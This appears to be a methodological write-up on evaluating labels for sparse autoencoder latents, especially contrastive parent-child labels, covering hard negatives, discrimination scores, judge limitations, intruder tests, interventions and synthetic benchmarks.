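In an invented example, a language model acts as the judge. It receives a label and 150 short passages. The Monday latent fires on 50 of them, a sibling latent fires without the Monday latent on another 50, and the remaining 50 are random. One random passage mentions a Thursday. The judge applies every label correctly.

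| Label | Child texts accepted | Random texts accepted | Sibling texts accepted | Recall | Precision, child and random texts | Precision, child and sibling texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of days of the week | 50 | 1 | 50 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| Monday | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Monday mornings | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

With random texts, the judge gets 99 of 100 passages right using "names of days of the week" and all 100 using "Monday", so only one passage separates a label that fits all seven single-day latents from one that fits only this latent. With sibling texts, the judge scores 50 using the broader label and 100 using "Monday". The label "Monday mornings" is too narrow, which can be detected only by measuring recall, so the test also needs child texts from the whole range of the latent's activations.

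Adding more random texts is inefficient. If one random passage in 50 names another weekday, it takes about 2,500 passages to find 50 that do. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for activating texts, since a random sample may contain none if the latent fires on about 0.01% of tokens. Detection avoids this by deliberately drawing texts that activate the latent, and a contrastive test has to deliberately draw texts that nearly activate it.

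Precision also depends on the mix of texts. The broad label's precision is 50% because the test uses equal numbers of child and sibling texts. In ordinary text where all seven days are equally common, it would be about 14%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

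### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are texts that resemble a latent's activating texts but do not activate it. EleutherAI tried to find them by comparing decoder directions. For each latent, the researchers took the ten latents with the most similar directions and used the ten texts that most strongly activated each one as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, then rose again when they used less similar latents.

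The test was somewhat unfair to the labels because the researchers did not remove negative texts on which the original latent also fired. For example, "Open Monday to Friday" could be one of the texts that activate a Friday latent most strongly, and a judge who correctly accepted it for the Monday latent would lose a point. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because a perfect label would still have a balanced accuracy of 75% if its latent fired on half of the supposed negatives.

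Decoder neighbors can also miss siblings, because siblings' decoder directions need not be similar. A contrastive test should therefore take its negatives from known siblings and the parent, then add ones from decoder neighbors.

In the group's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) warn again that random negatives become less useful as dictionaries get wider. EleutherAI's labeling software, Delphi, now has another way to find hard negatives. It can search for non-activating texts whose embeddings are close to those of activating texts, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

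Ma and colleagues also choose close negatives by similarity, and they replace the single-phrase label with a structured label that has several components. A tree-based method refines this label over several rounds. Both changes improved label quality, and the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. McCann describes the main bias as one toward recall.

The two parts of a contrastive label, the parent's concept and the condition, need different negatives, and texts with similar meanings are not always the right ones. "The vote on March 3" is close in meaning to "Monday's vote" but names no weekday, so even the broad label correctly excludes it. "Friday's vote" is a better test of the condition because only the condition can exclude it.

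### Does the label single out its latent?

McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure whether a label fits its own latent better than similar ones. For a latent $f$, he takes the $k$ latents $g$ whose firings overlap most with those of $f$, measured by Jaccard similarity. The judge sees the label of $f$ and two texts: $t^+$, on which $f$ fires but $g$ does not, and $t^-$, on which $g$ fires but $f$ does not. If $J(t)$ is the probability the judge gives that $f$ fires on a text, the score is

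$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet run the test, but he estimates that with eight comparison latents and four pairs of texts for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

The score excludes texts on which both latents fire, which solves the problem in EleutherAI's test. But Jaccard similarity is a poor way to choose the comparison latents for a contrastive label. Latents for Monday and Friday never fire on the same token, so their similarity is 0 and they would not be compared. The parent would be a candidate, but the score would then require texts on which the child fires and the parent doesn't. If the child fires on 100 texts and the parent also fires on 98 of them, only two such texts exist, and both are exceptions. Choosing the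 siblings directly and testing the parent separately would make more sense.

The same paper also has a measure that needs less compute, which divides a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. "Plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score because 101 latents share it. But rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without making it more informative.

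### Three tests

A contrastive label should pass three tests, each with its own texts.

This test checks whether the label distinguishes the child's texts from its siblings'. The judge receives the child's full label and a mix of texts on which either the child or one sibling fires. Each sibling should supply the same number of texts, so that good results on a common sibling don't hide a failure on a rare one.

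One test is whether the child's label implies the parent's. "Days of the week, restricted to Monday" contains the parent's label, so it would always pass if the judge only compared the wording. A better test is to write an ordinary label for the child without looking at the parent, then ask whether everything it describes also fits the parent's label. The judge can also apply the parent's label directly to the child's texts. A fitting label doesn't establish that the parent fires on those texts, because absorption can stop a genuine parent from firing.

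A vague parent label such as "words" passes this test too easily, because every label for a word implies it. The parent's label must also be precise, which may be harder to achieve for broad latents. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents responsible for the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more often redundant than others.

This test checks whether the condition, such as "Monday", predicts when the parent fires without the child. It uses only cases where the parent fires. The judge sees the condition and predicts whether the child fires too. If the parent fires 700 times and the child fires in 98 of those cases, a judge who always answers "no" is right 86% of the time. The result should therefore be reported as balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for that judge.

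A label can fail any one of these tests and still pass the other two:

| Child fires on | Supposed parent | Label being tested | Picks out the child from siblings | Implies the parent's label | Condition predicts the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday", but not in "Good Friday" | Days of the week | Days of the week, restricted to Friday | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Republican" and "Democrat" | Expressions of time | Political parties | Yes | No | Yes |
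| Repeated mentions of "Monday" | Days of the week | Days of the week, restricted to Monday | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, "Good Friday" has its own latent, which has absorbed those cases from the parent. The condition test contains no "Good Friday" texts because the parent does not fire on them, so only the sibling test shows that the label is missing an exception. The second row is the false child of the time latent that Cao and colleagues found. In the third row, the siblings are the latents for the other six days of the week. The label separates the child from all of them but wrongly includes first mentions of "Monday", where only the parent fires.

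The judge also needs to know which token is in question, since a passage can contain both "Monday" and "Friday". In fuzzing, a variant of detection, the judge sees each text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and most of the activations were on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". The judge could recognize the right verbs when they were marked, but not the contexts in which the latent fired.

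When a condition concerns context, the wrong marks should be on the same word in a different context. To test "repeated mentions of Monday", a tester could correctly mark the second "Monday" in some passages and wrongly mark the first in others. Putting the wrong marks on random words would make the test easy.

### When the judge cannot apply a good label

A careful label can get a low score because the judge has trouble using it. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label 27 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, using Neuronpedia and their own experiments. The researchers' labels averaged 58.0% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's. Delphi labeled one latent "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The researchers' label for the same latent, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent, scored 59%.

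Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the extra conditions confused the judge. The scores alone cannot rule out mistakes in the human labels, but contrastive labels could clearly confuse a judge in the same way, since they consist partly of conditions. One safeguard is to test the judge on rules that a short program can check, such as "the second 'Monday' in a passage". If the judge does badly on those, a low score for a real label is weak evidence against that label.

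The same project shows why a label should be tested on different texts from the ones used to improve it. An automated agent that could write and test hypotheses made 45 attempts at rewording one label to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the latent any further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. High scores obtained this way may reflect how easily the judge can apply the label.

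### Why labels cannot settle whether a match is right

The evaluations of SAE Match and semantic optimal transport both used a language model to judge whether the labels or captions of matched latents were similar. This tests the matching method and the labels together, so a bad label can make a good match fail, as would happen with the six differently labeled "panic" latents in GPT-2 Small. If each label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels are right for only 64% of perfect matches.

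Vague labels make different latents look alike. Two latents labeled "days of the week" look like a perfect match even if one fires only on Monday and the other only on Friday. In the collection McCann studied, a randomly chosen partner for a latent labeled "plural nouns" would have a 14% chance of having the identical label. An evaluation that compares labels should therefore report how often random pairs pass.

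Contrastive labels make the problem worse because the child's label is written using the parent's label, which the match supplied. The two labels will then agree whether or not the match is correct, so the evidence for the match has to come from something other than their agreement.

### Comparing texts without labels

One option is to compare the activating texts directly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a judge four texts that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, then ask the judge to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and people averaged 64% on 105 latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

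This test could be adapted to contrastive labels by taking the four texts from the Monday latent and the intruder from a sibling latent. If the judge finds the intruder, the difference is visible in the texts. If it finds the intruder but fails when given the label, the label probably doesn't capture that difference. If it fails both with and without the label, there may be no visible difference to describe. For two latents that are supposed to be the same, the judge should do no better than chance when the texts come from one and the intruder from the other.

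The texts should activate their latents with similar strength. In another experiment, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the same latent, four from the highest tenth of its activations and one from the lowest. Llama 3.1 70B identified the weakly activating text 51% of the time. Two good counterparts could therefore look different only because one set of texts had weaker activations.

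### Newly written texts and interventions

Newly written texts can test a condition more directly because the writer can change one thing at a time. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the suspected cause of the activation, as well as texts that should not activate the latent. Sentences about music videos helped show that one latent responded to recorded evidence rather than to "video" in general. To compare a Monday latent with a weekday latent, a tester could write "the shop closes on Monday" and "the shop closes on Friday", then check that the weekday latent fires on both and the Monday latent only on the first.

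In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for counterexamples by having a language model write texts that activate a supposed reasoning latent without containing reasoning, as well as paraphrases that keep the meaning but stop the latent from firing. They also insert individual tokens into other texts. Similarly, replacing "Monday" with "the day after Sunday" could show whether a Monday latent responds to the day or only to the word.

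Generated texts can also test a match without a label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4.1 writes texts similar to those that most strongly activate a latent, and the latent's score is how often it fires on them. A researcher could run the same texts through a second dictionary and compare how often the supposed counterpart fires with how often the original latent does. The original's rate is the right baseline because many interpretable latents fail to fire on such texts.

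Texts written to fit a label may not be typical. In two examples from He and colleagues, such texts activated the latent more strongly than any text on its Neuronpedia page. They are good evidence that a latent responds to something, but not of how often it does so in ordinary text.

Interventions test what a latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues strengthen a latent while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the label $z$ becomes to a second model that reads the result:

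$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

Intervention scoring compares interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one can force the model to write the same thing every time. Labels with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so the method can help with latents that are easier to describe by their output. One such latent makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. For a contrastive label, strengthening the child should favor its own condition over those of its siblings. To test a match without labels, a researcher can remove each latent in turn and compare the changes in output, as Li did with image models.

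### Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the correct feature hierarchy in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore creates artificial activations with a known hierarchy. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one sibling is active at a time. The features also have correlated activity and overlapping directions, as researchers expect in real models.

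The benchmark matches each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and checks whether the two fire together. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information the SAE missed. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

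These scores evaluate one dictionary at a time, but the same data could test matching. A researcher could train a narrow and a wide dictionary, link each latent to a true feature, and count how many of the proposed parents are parents in the true hierarchy. Some latents would not clearly match a single feature, because the recommended dictionaries have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features and latents often mix several. The artificial hierarchy gives each child only one parent, so it cannot test how a method handles compositions such as "blue square".

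SynthSAEBench generates activation vectors without any text, so it can test matches but not labels. Zhang and Wang partly fill this gap by testing scoring rules on 80 synthetic features for which the data generator determined which of two explanations was right. A similar test for contrastive labels could generate texts from explicit rules, with one rule for the parent feature and an added condition for each child.

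Any of these checks also needs a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures. For contrastive labels, one baseline is to swap the conditions among siblings, so that the Monday latent gets "restricted to Friday". If the scores barely change, the test is not sensitive to the condition. It also helps to repeat the test with different random samples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked a standard set of SAE measures in three ways, including repeated runs on the same SAE, and found that two of the measures were too unreliable to use at their usual settings.
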